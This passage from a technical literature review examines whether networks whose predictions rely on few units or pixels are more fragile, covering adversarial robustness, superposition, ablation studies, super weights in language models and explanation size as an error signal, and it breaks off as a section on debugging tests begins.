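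Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, define a neuron's sensitivity as the average change in its activation between clean images and attacked versions of them, whereas Fidel and colleagues define it as the change under random noise. Zhang and colleagues compared each last-layer neuron's sensitivity with its contribution to the wrong answer that the attacker had chosen, and found an average rank correlation of 0.43 on CIFAR-10. The neurons that attacks change most therefore tend to contribute more to the resulting mistake, but the link is moderate. Because the comparison used contributions to the wrong answer after an attack, it can't show whether concentrated contributions on the clean image would have given a warning.

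In two studies, removing sensitive neurons or weakening them too much reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive 10 percent of neurons. Multiplying these outputs by 0.95 made the model more robust than doing the same to other neurons, with similar accuracy on clean images. At about 0.7, the model could no longer classify clean images. Suri and Evans removed the 20 percent of neurons that were most sensitive by their own definition, and both accuracy and robustness fell.

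Training the sensitive neurons to respond more steadily worked better. When Zhang and colleagues added this to adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 37.4 to 39.6 percent. Applying it to all neurons gave 37.9 percent, and applying it to a random tenth gave 35.5 percent. Some neurons matter more than others for robustness, but the gains are small, and Zhang and colleagues selected neurons by how much their activations changed under attack, not by how much attribution they received.

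### Models with concentrated weights

Some networks resemble the lopsided model in that a few neurons or directions hold most of the weight, which makes the networks easy to compress. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied whether this makes whole models easier to attack.

Suppose a layer stretches or shrinks changes along ten independent directions, by factors whose squares add up to 10. If all ten factors are 1, a change of size $e$ is still of size $e$ after the layer. If one factor is 3.2 and the rest are 0, a change in that one direction grows to 3.2$e$. Barsbey and colleagues prove a general upper limit on the largest stretch:

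$$\|W\|_2\le\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\,\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

$\|W\|_F$ is the overall size of the layer's weights and $h$ is its width. The $k$ largest factors hold all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the total, and $\beta$ measures how unequal those $k$ factors are. For a fixed overall size, the limit rises as fewer directions dominate. An upper limit only shows that a large stretch is possible, so the experiments have to establish whether attackers can exploit it.

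In a small network that reads handwritten digits, Barsbey and colleagues kept the overall size of the first layer's weights fixed while concentrating them in fewer directions. Accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the attacks aligned more closely with the dominant directions. Concentrating weights in fewer neurons also made larger networks easier to attack, including ResNet-18 (an image classifier), a vision transformer, and CLIP, which matches images with text. Adversarial training made models more robust, but adversarially trained models with more concentrated weights were still easier to attack than those with less concentrated weights.

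Increasing the overall size of the weights made networks more vulnerable to attacks tailored to each image, but not to universal adversarial examples, in which one pattern of changes fools the model on many images. Concentrating the weights made networks vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

This is fairly strong evidence that concentrated weights make a model more fragile. But concentrated weights don't always produce concentrated credit, because a model with a few dominant neurons can still spread its credit widely on an input that barely activates them. Earlier results on sparsity and robustness also conflict. Barsbey and colleagues cite studies in which sparser networks were more robust, and one in which moderate sparsity improved robustness but extreme sparsity reduced it.

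### Adversarial training and concentrated attributions

Models trained to resist attack often have more concentrated input attributions than ordinary models. One reason is that real features, unlike the ten units in the linear example, are not equally informative. Suppose every weight is 1, and one model scores 1 from a single strong feature with a value of 1, while another scores 1 from ten weak features with values of 0.1. An attack that lowers every feature by 0.1 reduces the first score to 0.9 and the second to 0. Relying on a few strong features is therefore safer against this kind of attack.

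Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analyze this for networks with a single layer. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the training loss is $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is a convex function that never decreases. If an attacker can move every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst case is

$$g\Big(\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|-y\,w\cdot x\Big)$$

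so every nonzero weight has a cost. Their main theorem describes how weights change on average in one step of adversarial training. For a single feature that is independent of the others once the label is known, and whose weight $w_i$ is not zero, it gives

$$\operatorname{sgn}(w_i)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta w_i]\le\overline{g'}\,\big(\operatorname{sgn}(w_i)\,a_i-\varepsilon\big)$$

The left side is positive if the weight moves away from zero and negative if it moves toward zero. On the right, $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss, and $a_i$ is the feature's strength, the average of $y\,x_i$ after centering. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the weight of a feature with a strength of 0.1 moves toward zero even when its sign is correct, while a feature with a strength of 0.8 can keep a large weight. In a one-layer network, integrated gradients are proportional to each weight times the feature's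 distance from the baseline, so a model with few large weights also has concentrated attributions.

The theorem covers one training step in a one-layer network, but Chalasani and colleagues found the same pattern in deep image classifiers. They computed the Gini index of the absolute integrated gradients on each test input, and compared adversarially trained models with ordinary models and with models trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Gains in the table are relative to the ordinary model. The first three datasets contain images. The other two contain tabular data, and the models trained on them have one layer.

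| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (email) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On the tabular data, the weight penalty concentrated attributions almost as much as adversarial training did. On images it had much less effect, so in deep networks the concentration probably doesn't come just from having fewer large weights.

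The kind of attack used in training can also affect how sparse saliency maps are. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer. It proves that, as the network and the training data grow and the attack budget shrinks at suitable rates, the trained models approach a classifier that, among the most accurate ones possible, has the lowest combined penalty on complexity and slope. If the attacker can move every pixel by a fixed amount, the slope penalty is the average sum of the absolute slopes, which favors maps with many values near zero. A Euclidean budget leads to a penalty on the Euclidean length of the slopes, which does not favor such maps. The training objective in the proof is identical to adversarial training for certain losses and close to it for others.

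*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports a similar result with a different measure of reliance on the input, the size of a formal explanation. A formal explanation is a set of pixels that guarantees the model's answer as long as they stay fixed and the others change only within set limits. Adversarial training tended to shrink these sets in a network that reads handwritten digits. This partly follows from the definition, because an explanation can leave out a pixel if small changes to it don't affect the network.

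A newer comparison of standard and robust versions of CLIP only partly supports the pattern. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict CLIP's representation of a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it. They scored each pixel by covering patches of the picture and measuring how much worse the scan then matched it. The entropy of these pixel scores was high for standard CLIP and for both kinds of robust CLIP, so none had concentrated attributions at the pixel level. When Bok and colleagues merged neighboring pixels into larger blocks, entropy fell for the robust versions but stayed about the same for standard CLIP.

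Covering whole patches gives neighboring pixels similar scores, which may hide concentration in single pixels. These attributions also explain a match between a scan and a picture rather than a classification. The study shows that the difference between robust and standard models can depend on the size of the regions being scored, but it doesn't refute Chalasani and colleagues.

The results for pixels and for neurons are also compatible, because a model can rely on a small part of the picture and still process it with many neurons. Suri and Evans found that adversarial training left more last-layer neurons inactive than ordinary training did, whereas their sensitivity penalty left almost all of them active. Both methods made PGD attacks less successful, so neither high nor low activation sparsity reliably indicates robustness, even within the same layer.

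### Features that share units

Units may also be vulnerable because several features share them. Networks can represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that in small networks, vulnerability to attack closely followed the number of features per dimension, but it does not establish how much this matters in practice.

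*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) explains how such attacks work. Suppose a network has two units and represents cat evidence as the direction (1, 0), dog evidence as (0, 1) and truck evidence as (−0.6, 0.8). It scores each class by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in that class's direction and adding the results. An input with cat evidence of 1 produces activations of (1, 0) and scores of 1 for cat, 0 for dog and −0.6 for truck. Adding truck evidence of 0.75 changes the activations to (0.55, 0.6) and the scores to 0.55 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.15 for truck. The network now answers dog, although the input contains no dog evidence and still has more cat evidence than truck evidence.

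With a third unit, each class could have its own unit. The same truck evidence would then leave the cat score at 1 and the dog score at 0, and the prediction would still be cat. Before the attack, one unit gets all the attribution for the cat score in both networks, so their attributions are equally concentrated, but only the network with shared units makes the mistake.

In general, the best attack with a Euclidean budget changes each input feature $i$ by an amount proportional to

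$$v_i\cdot(v_r-v_c)$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's direction, $v_c$ is the direction of the current class and $v_r$ is the direction of the class the attacker wants. This is 1.4 for the truck feature in the example and only 1 for the dog feature, so adding truck evidence is a better way to get the answer "dog" than adding dog evidence.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the formula on small networks with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The changes that PGD found had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted changes, where 1 means the same direction. Random changes averaged 0. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The account also helps explain why adversarial examples for one model often fool others. When correlations in the training data led separately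 trained networks to arrange their features in similar ways, 94 percent of attacks on one network also fooled another, compared with 18 percent when the features were uncorrelated.

For a more realistic test, they took a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and forced its ten classes through a layer of 10, 5, 3 or 2 dimensions. Accuracy under attack fell with fewer dimensions, even after adjusting for the drop in accuracy on clean images from 81 to 54 percent. They imposed this bottleneck themselves, so the experiment can't show how much superposition contributes to attacks on ordinary networks.

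*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) goes further and proposes that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. It reports that adversarial training changes the amount of superposition in ResNet-18, which has no such bottleneck. *Feature Purification* (2020) also connects adversarial training with less mixing of features. In its experiments, the input changes that fooled ordinary models were dense mixtures of features, while those that fooled robust models were purer.

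But superposition can't be the only cause. Stevinson and colleagues also attacked a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. Its features don't overlap, but it depends on precise values of sines and cosines, and small input changes that disturbed those values produced wrong answers.

### Comparisons on clean inputs

A direct test of the hypothesis would measure how concentrated each prediction's attributions are over internal units on clean inputs, then check whether predictions with more concentrated attributions can be overturned by smaller changes. A literature search found no study that did this.

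The closest study, *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020), examines software that detects malicious Android apps. The detectors represent each app by more than a million yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker can safely add only a few features, and removing existing ones might break the malware. In the linear example, changing a single unit by 1 lowers the even model's score by 1 point and the lopsided model's by 10, so even weights should help against this kind of attack.

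Melis and colleagues compared five classification algorithms on two datasets and found a strong connection between even attributions and robustness. The connection held for integrated gradients and for the slope times the input, but plain slopes were not reliably informative. If the baseline is an app with no features, the first two methods assign zero attribution to the features an attacker will add, because the original app lacks them. The connection therefore probably reflects how evenly each detector weights its features in general, more than anything particular to one app. The study also used input features instead of internal units, and it measured how robustness declined as the attacker added features, not the smallest change that would succeed.

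Researchers already have tools for the missing experiment. Fidel and colleagues describe HopSkipJump, an attack that finds a point where the model's answer changes and then gradually reduces its distance from the original input. The final distance estimates the smallest successful change, which researchers could compare with the Gini index or effective number of units for the same prediction. They would need to compare inputs with similar gaps between the top two scores, since a prediction with a small gap is usually easier to overturn however its credit is distributed.

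## What switching off units reveals about whole networks

Researchers can directly test how much a network relies on its units by switching units off and measuring how far accuracy falls. Switching off (ablating) one unit at a time misses cases where one unit can compensate for the loss of another, so some studies switch off more and more units until all are off. Plotting accuracy against the share of units switched off gives a cumulative ablation curve.

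### The cumulative ablation curve

To draw the curve, a researcher puts the units in random order, sets the first one's activation to zero for every input and measures accuracy. The researcher then switches off the second unit as well, measures again, and continues until accuracy falls to chance. The researcher repeats this with several random orders and averages the results. The table gives invented figures for two networks that sort images into ten classes.

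| Share of units off | Accuracy of network A | Accuracy of network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 95% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The area under the curve summarizes each column as one number. With straight lines joining the points, the area is 0.675 for A and 0.40 for B, so B is the more fragile network.

Morcos and colleagues used these curves to compare networks that memorize with networks that learn real patterns. They shuffled some of the training labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing. They tested a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They measured accuracy on the training images, because no network can predict random labels on new images. All the networks started with close to 100 percent accuracy. Those trained on shuffled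 labels lost accuracy faster as units were switched off, although a larger share of shuffled labels didn't always mean a faster fall.

A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The networks had the same architecture and training images, and differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The five that generalized best to new images withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, networks with a smaller area under the ablation curve tended to generalize worse, but the networks fell into separate clusters instead of following a smooth trend. Morcos and colleagues suspect that the training procedure may have caused the jump between clusters.

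If this link is dependable, the curve could help developers choose between models without any test data. In one trial on the digit network, the area began to shrink at the point in training when the test error and training error diverged. In another, Morcos and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of settings, twice each, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between area and test accuracy. They then repeatedly drew 48 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. It was the most accurate of the 48 only 13 percent of the time, but it was in the top five 83 percent of the time and on average was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the best.

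Training with dropout can make the curve misleading. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, so the network learns to work without that fraction. Digit-classifying networks that had memorized shuffled labels with dropout stayed accurate until about that fraction of units was off, then lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorizing network can copy its information to just enough spare units to stay accurate under dropout. Measuring accuracy at a single point on the curve could therefore miss the memorization.

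### Random and targeted ablation

Random ablation does more damage to networks that rely on many units than to those that rely on a few. Suppose a layer has 100 units, and a network fails if it loses any unit it relies on. Switching off ten units at random makes the network fail 19 percent of the time if it relies on two units, and 90 percent of the time if it relies on twenty. The network that relies on two units looks more robust in this test, although anyone who knew which two they were could break it by switching off either one.

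Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) found this kind of reversal in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*. They approximated a layer's activations on a batch of images by a small number of patterns, each a fixed mixture of units. When they kept only those patterns, networks trained on correct labels stayed accurate with fewer patterns than networks that had memorized. When they instead removed those patterns and kept the remainder, the networks trained on correct labels lost the most accuracy.

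Collins and colleagues conclude that networks that generalize well resist random ablation but not the removal of specific important directions. This doesn't dispute the measurements of Morcos and colleagues, but it challenges their interpretation that good networks rely less on single directions. Collins and colleagues also found that random ablation was a weaker indicator of generalization than their own method, which keeps only the main patterns. Across 96 CIFAR-10 networks, the area under the random ablation curve had a correlation of −0.61 with generalization error, compared with −0.82 for the area from their method.

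One of their experiments compares classes within a single image classifier, VGG-19. The researchers compressed the model's activations into a few patterns and measured how well it still recognized each of 50 ImageNet classes. Classes that held up better under compression, and so depended on fewer directions, also had higher accuracy on test images, with a correlation of 0.78. But the patterns describe activations across a batch of images, so the result doesn't show whether a prediction for a single image is more reliable when its attribution is concentrated.

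### Damage to particular classes

Average accuracy can hide large losses in a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off single units in image classifiers and measured accuracy on new images for each class. One of the networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of places, and one of its units responded to beds. Switching off that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

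Removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half the units in the same layer. Some large drops would turn up by chance in a search through 365 classes, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on random mixtures of units, and the worst drops were smaller. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

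This also settles part of a disagreement about how much specialized units matter. Morcos and colleagues had found that units responding mainly to one class were no more important to overall performance than other units, and suggested that they might even be harmful. Zhou and colleagues got the same result for overall accuracy, but found that switching off more specialized units caused a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class.

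Reliance on a unit therefore varies between inputs to the same network, which a cumulative ablation curve can't show. However, Zhou and colleagues measured what happens when a unit is missing. A bedroom prediction may depend heavily on the bed unit and still be very reliable as long as that unit works.

### Critical weights and neurons in language models

In many language models, removing a few well-chosen parts ruins performance on every kind of text. Researchers usually measure the damage with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the correct next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

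The smallest such part is a single parameter, one of the billions of numbers learned in training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing one parameter could raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such parameters super weights. Llama-7B has only one, according to Apple, whose researchers did the work. Removing thousands of the model's other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did little harm.

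A super weight matters because it produces an enormous activation that later layers pass along. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already studied these activations in LLaMA2-7B in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). On a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 values in a layer's output were massive, and the largest was about 10,000 times the median. Setting the four to zero cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69 to 37 percent. Setting each to its usual average instead left accuracy and perplexity almost unchanged.

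Some models are less fragile. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 5 to 26,000,000 in Mistral-7B but hardly changed it in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers found no clear way to predict which models would collapse.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to an input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and switched them off in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 neurons. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, scores on all seven benchmarks then fell to zero.

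In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had published for five models, and all five models collapsed. The table gives examples from these studies, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text.

| Study | Model | What the researchers set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
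|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | OLMo-1B | 2 weights | 13.1 | 47,951 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | OLMo-7B | 2 weights | 9.6 | 42,024 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 6 weights | 9.5 | 3,543 |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA2-13B | 2 activations | 4.9 | 5,729 |
| Owen and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | All massive activations | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Qin and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 3 neurons | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
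| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 45 neurons | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | 3 neurons | 10.2 | 22,400 |

Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and about 2,000-fold in the 72-billion-parameter model, which is still a complete collapse. Qin and colleagues' abstract combines these two results and seems to attribute the larger rise to the 72-billion-parameter model.

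Subramanian and colleagues also removed the two largest weights they could find in the relevant layers of five models with no published super weights, and saw no effect. They take this as evidence that super weights aren't universal, but it may only show that size is a poor way to find critical parts. One of the five was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose perplexity Qin and colleagues raised from 12 to 401 by switching off 11 neurons. A neuron involves many weights, so the model may have critical neurons even if no individual weight is critical.

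Random damage can look different. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, imitated hardware faults by flipping random bits in the parameters of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, low error rates mostly produced fluent answers with faulty reasoning. At higher rates, the models also mixed languages and broke off answers early, and at the highest rates they produced nonsense. On programming tasks, the change from faulty logic to nonsense was abrupt. Flipping a bit can make a parameter enormous instead of removing it, so these experiments don't test only the effects of missing parts.

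### Units that every input needs

The same weights and neurons are critical for almost any text, so they can't help tell a good prediction from a bad one. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found nine weight positions that produced the largest activation spikes in every passage. Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons whether they used news or biography, English or Chinese, as long as the text had more than ten tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the hidden states of tokens with massive activations stay very similar across diverse inputs.

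A warning score has to differ between right and wrong answers. If a model depends on the same three neurons for every answer, a detector based on that dependence has an AUROC of 0.5. Neurons whose activity changes with the correctness of the answer could still be informative, and some neurons linked to hallucination may behave this way.

Such constant units can also hide differences in the rest of the network. Suppose one unit gets 90 percent of the credit for every prediction. In one prediction, a single other unit gets the remaining 10 percent, and in another, ten units share it equally. The effective number of units, calculated from squared shares, is 1.22 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. Without the constant unit, the effective numbers are 1 and 10.

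Ablation scores can exclude the effect of a unit's constant activation if the unit is set to its average instead of zero. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation averaged 2,557 and varied by only about 141 between texts, and fixing it at its average did no harm. Its ablation score would therefore be huge with zero as the replacement and close to nothing with the average. Averages aren't always less damaging, however. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks.

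Comparing the size of massive activations between models may not help either. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that their size varied largely independently of perplexity across training runs. But in four runs with different learning rates, larger activations mostly coincided with lower (better) perplexity.

### Compensation after ablation

Ablation is further complicated because the rest of the network can respond to the missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using factual prompts such as one about the sport a baseball player plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the score of the model's answer, leaving aside anything later layers do with it. The ablation effect is how much the score falls when they replace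 the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than usual. Some later MLP layers normally lower the leading answer's score, and they did so less when the attention layer's output was replaced. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing units can't explain this compensation.

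In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the rest of the model compensates for when that head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

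Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing its final scores, a language model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, $S$. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in the score is

$$\Delta=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}$$

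where $\ell$ is the original score and $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

Self-repair is rarely complete, and it varies widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcorrects and gives the correct token a higher score than before. For some heads with large direct effects, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relationship between the direct effect on a token and the result of ablation.

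Testing only some of the units in a group can similarly miss the group's importance. Qin and colleagues switched off every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Switching off any one raised the model's perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and switching off any three raised it to at most 24.9, but switching off all four raised it to 1.6 million.

Other units may take over when one is switched off, so a small ablation effect doesn't show that the model made no use of that unit. The answer may also stay the same without a unit that made a large direct contribution. For example, two predictions may have the same concentration of direct credit, with most of it going to one attention head, even though the model can make up for the loss of that head in only one case.

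## Concentration, confidence and mistakes in image classifiers

Concentrated attributions can serve as an everyday warning sign only if the predictions that have them are less confident, or more often wrong, than the same classifier's other predictions when nobody has attacked the input or switched off a unit. The evidence on this is indirect. Most of the relevant studies look at pixels or words instead of internal units, and some measure where the attribution falls but not how concentrated it is.

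### How many pixels a prediction needs

Explanation size, the number of pixels that must stay fixed to guarantee a prediction, is one measure of how much of the input the prediction depends on. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared explanation size for correct and incorrect predictions in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the first version of *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*.

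Their method first calculates how low the predicted class's score could fall if each pixel varied alone within a small limit. It then goes through the pixels, starting with those that can lower the score least. At each step, verification software tries to prove that no combination of changes to the next pixel and those already allowed to vary can change the predicted class. If the proof succeeds, the method lets that pixel vary too. If the software finds a counterexample or reaches no conclusion, the pixel stays fixed.

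Suppose an image has four pixels whose effects add up, and the classifier's answer changes once the total drop exceeds the gap between the top two scores.

| Gap between the top two scores | Largest drop each pixel can cause | Explanation size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 1.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the first three pixels together can lower the gap by only 0.7, so only the fourth has to stay fixed. With a smaller gap, the same pixels give an explanation size of 3. If one pixel has all the influence, the size is 1 again despite the small gap. A small explanation can therefore come from a clear-cut decision or from sensitivity concentrated in a few pixels.

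Wu and colleagues measured explanation size in two small networks that classify handwritten digits, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. Each image has 784 pixels. The table gives average sizes, based on 300 images per group and excluding images where every pixel could vary without changing the answer.

| Training | Images | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 177 | 399 |
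| Ordinary | Attacked | 466 | 562 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 128 | 311 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 299 | 536 |

Explaining wrong answers took more pixels than explaining correct ones in all four comparisons. If a small explanation counts as concentrated reliance, this is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But large explanations aren't specific to mistakes. In the ordinary network, explaining correct answers on attacked images took more pixels than explaining wrong answers on clean images.

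To test explanation size as an error detector, Wu and colleagues collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions each from MNIST and GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs. They compared the AUROC of explanation size with that of the model's maximum confidence and described size as competitive on both datasets. A simple classifier that used both measures separated correct from incorrect predictions with 82 percent accuracy on MNIST and 73 percent on GTSRB, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Wu and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy with confidence alone, so it is unclear from these figures how much size adds.

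Explanation size might add little to the gap between the top two scores as a warning sign of error. Wrong answers often have a small gap, and the four-pixel example shows that a small gap alone can increase explanation size. Comparing right and wrong answers with equal gaps would separate the effect of the gap from the effect of being wrong, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

Size did detect unfamiliar images better than confidence. When a digit classifier was given grayscale photographs, size had an AUROC of 0.93 for images from CIFAR-10 and 0.98 for traffic signs. This is a fairly easy test, though, because photographs look very different from digits.

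Explanation size also depends on the order in which the method tries the pixels. The final set is minimal in that the method can't release any single pixel from it, but a different order may produce a smaller set. On one traffic sign network, a better order reduced the average from 529 pixels to 334. Because the method counts pixels, it doesn't measure how many internal units a prediction relies on.

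### Confident answers from one or two words

Guaranteeing that a prediction will survive every small change to the other pixels is demanding. If the prediction only has to survive deleting the rest of the input, a very small part may be enough to preserve it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this for language models in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, using a procedure they call input reduction.

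They define a word's importance as the drop in the model's confidence when they delete the word. To save time, they estimate this drop from the gradient of the output. They delete the least important word, recalculate the importance of the others, and repeat as long as the model's answer stays the same. A broader search, which also tries deleting other unimportant words, leaves even fewer words.

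The experiments covered three tasks: answering a question about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering a question about a picture (VQA), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). Human accuracy in the table is a word-overlap score for SQuAD and a range across the three labels for SNLI.

| Task | Average number of words left | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, leftover words |
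|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 81% | 32% |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76% | 41% |
| SNLI | 1.5 | 55–76% | 28–61% |

The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one case, Feng and colleagues reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people chose between the words left after reduction and the same number of randomly selected words, they showed little preference for either.

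A prediction with narrow support can therefore be confident and correct. But Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or one of the two sentences and left the paragraph, picture or other sentence intact, so the support is narrow only in the part they shortened. They also don't report whether wrong answers reduce to fewer words than right ones, so input reduction remains untested as a way to detect errors.

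The leftover words also differ from the words that get the most credit in the full text. Feng and colleagues describe a question that asks where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, paired with a paragraph that names two teams and two practice grounds. The model gave "Broncos" the lowest importance of any word, although people can't answer the question without it. In another question, deleting one unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least. A concentration score for the full question may therefore change a lot after a trivial edit.

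Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence, since the models had never been trained to be uncertain about meaningless fragments. They trained the models further to spread their probabilities more evenly on the leftover words. Accuracy on full inputs hardly changed, but the average number of words left rose from 2.3 to 5.0 on SQuAD and by smaller amounts on the other two tasks. The amount of input a model needs to stay confident therefore depends partly on its training, even among similarly accurate models.

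### Credit on the object and confidence

Researchers can check whether the attribution falls on the object in the picture, rather than count pixels. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability* (2024), Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues related this to the classifier's confidence. They selected 1,200 photographs, split equally among low (below 0.5), intermediate and high (0.9 or more) confidence, and outlined the object in each by hand. They then divided the average attribution of the object's pixels by that of the background pixels, and called the result the signal-to-noise ratio.

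In adversarially trained models, the ratio rose with confidence for five of the six attribution methods. The rise was statistically significant for plain slopes, integrated gradients, and the slope times the input. The ratio compares two parts of the same map, so it avoids the problem that the overall size of attributions can depend on the model's probability.

But the ratio doesn't measure concentration. Suppose an object covers 25 of an image's 100 pixels. If every object pixel scores 1 and every background pixel scores 0.1, the ratio is 10 and the effective number of pixels, calculated from squared shares, is 41. If one object pixel instead scores 25 and the others score 0, the ratio is still 10, but the effective number is 1.7. The object received relatively more credit when these models were confident, but that credit could have been spread over many pixels or few. Santos and colleagues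 also compared predictions by confidence, not by whether they were correct.

### Attribution maps as fault finders

Attribution maps would be useful even without a measure of concentration if attribution to the wrong part of an image revealed a fault in the classifier. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted known faults in image classifiers and checked whether the maps revealed them.

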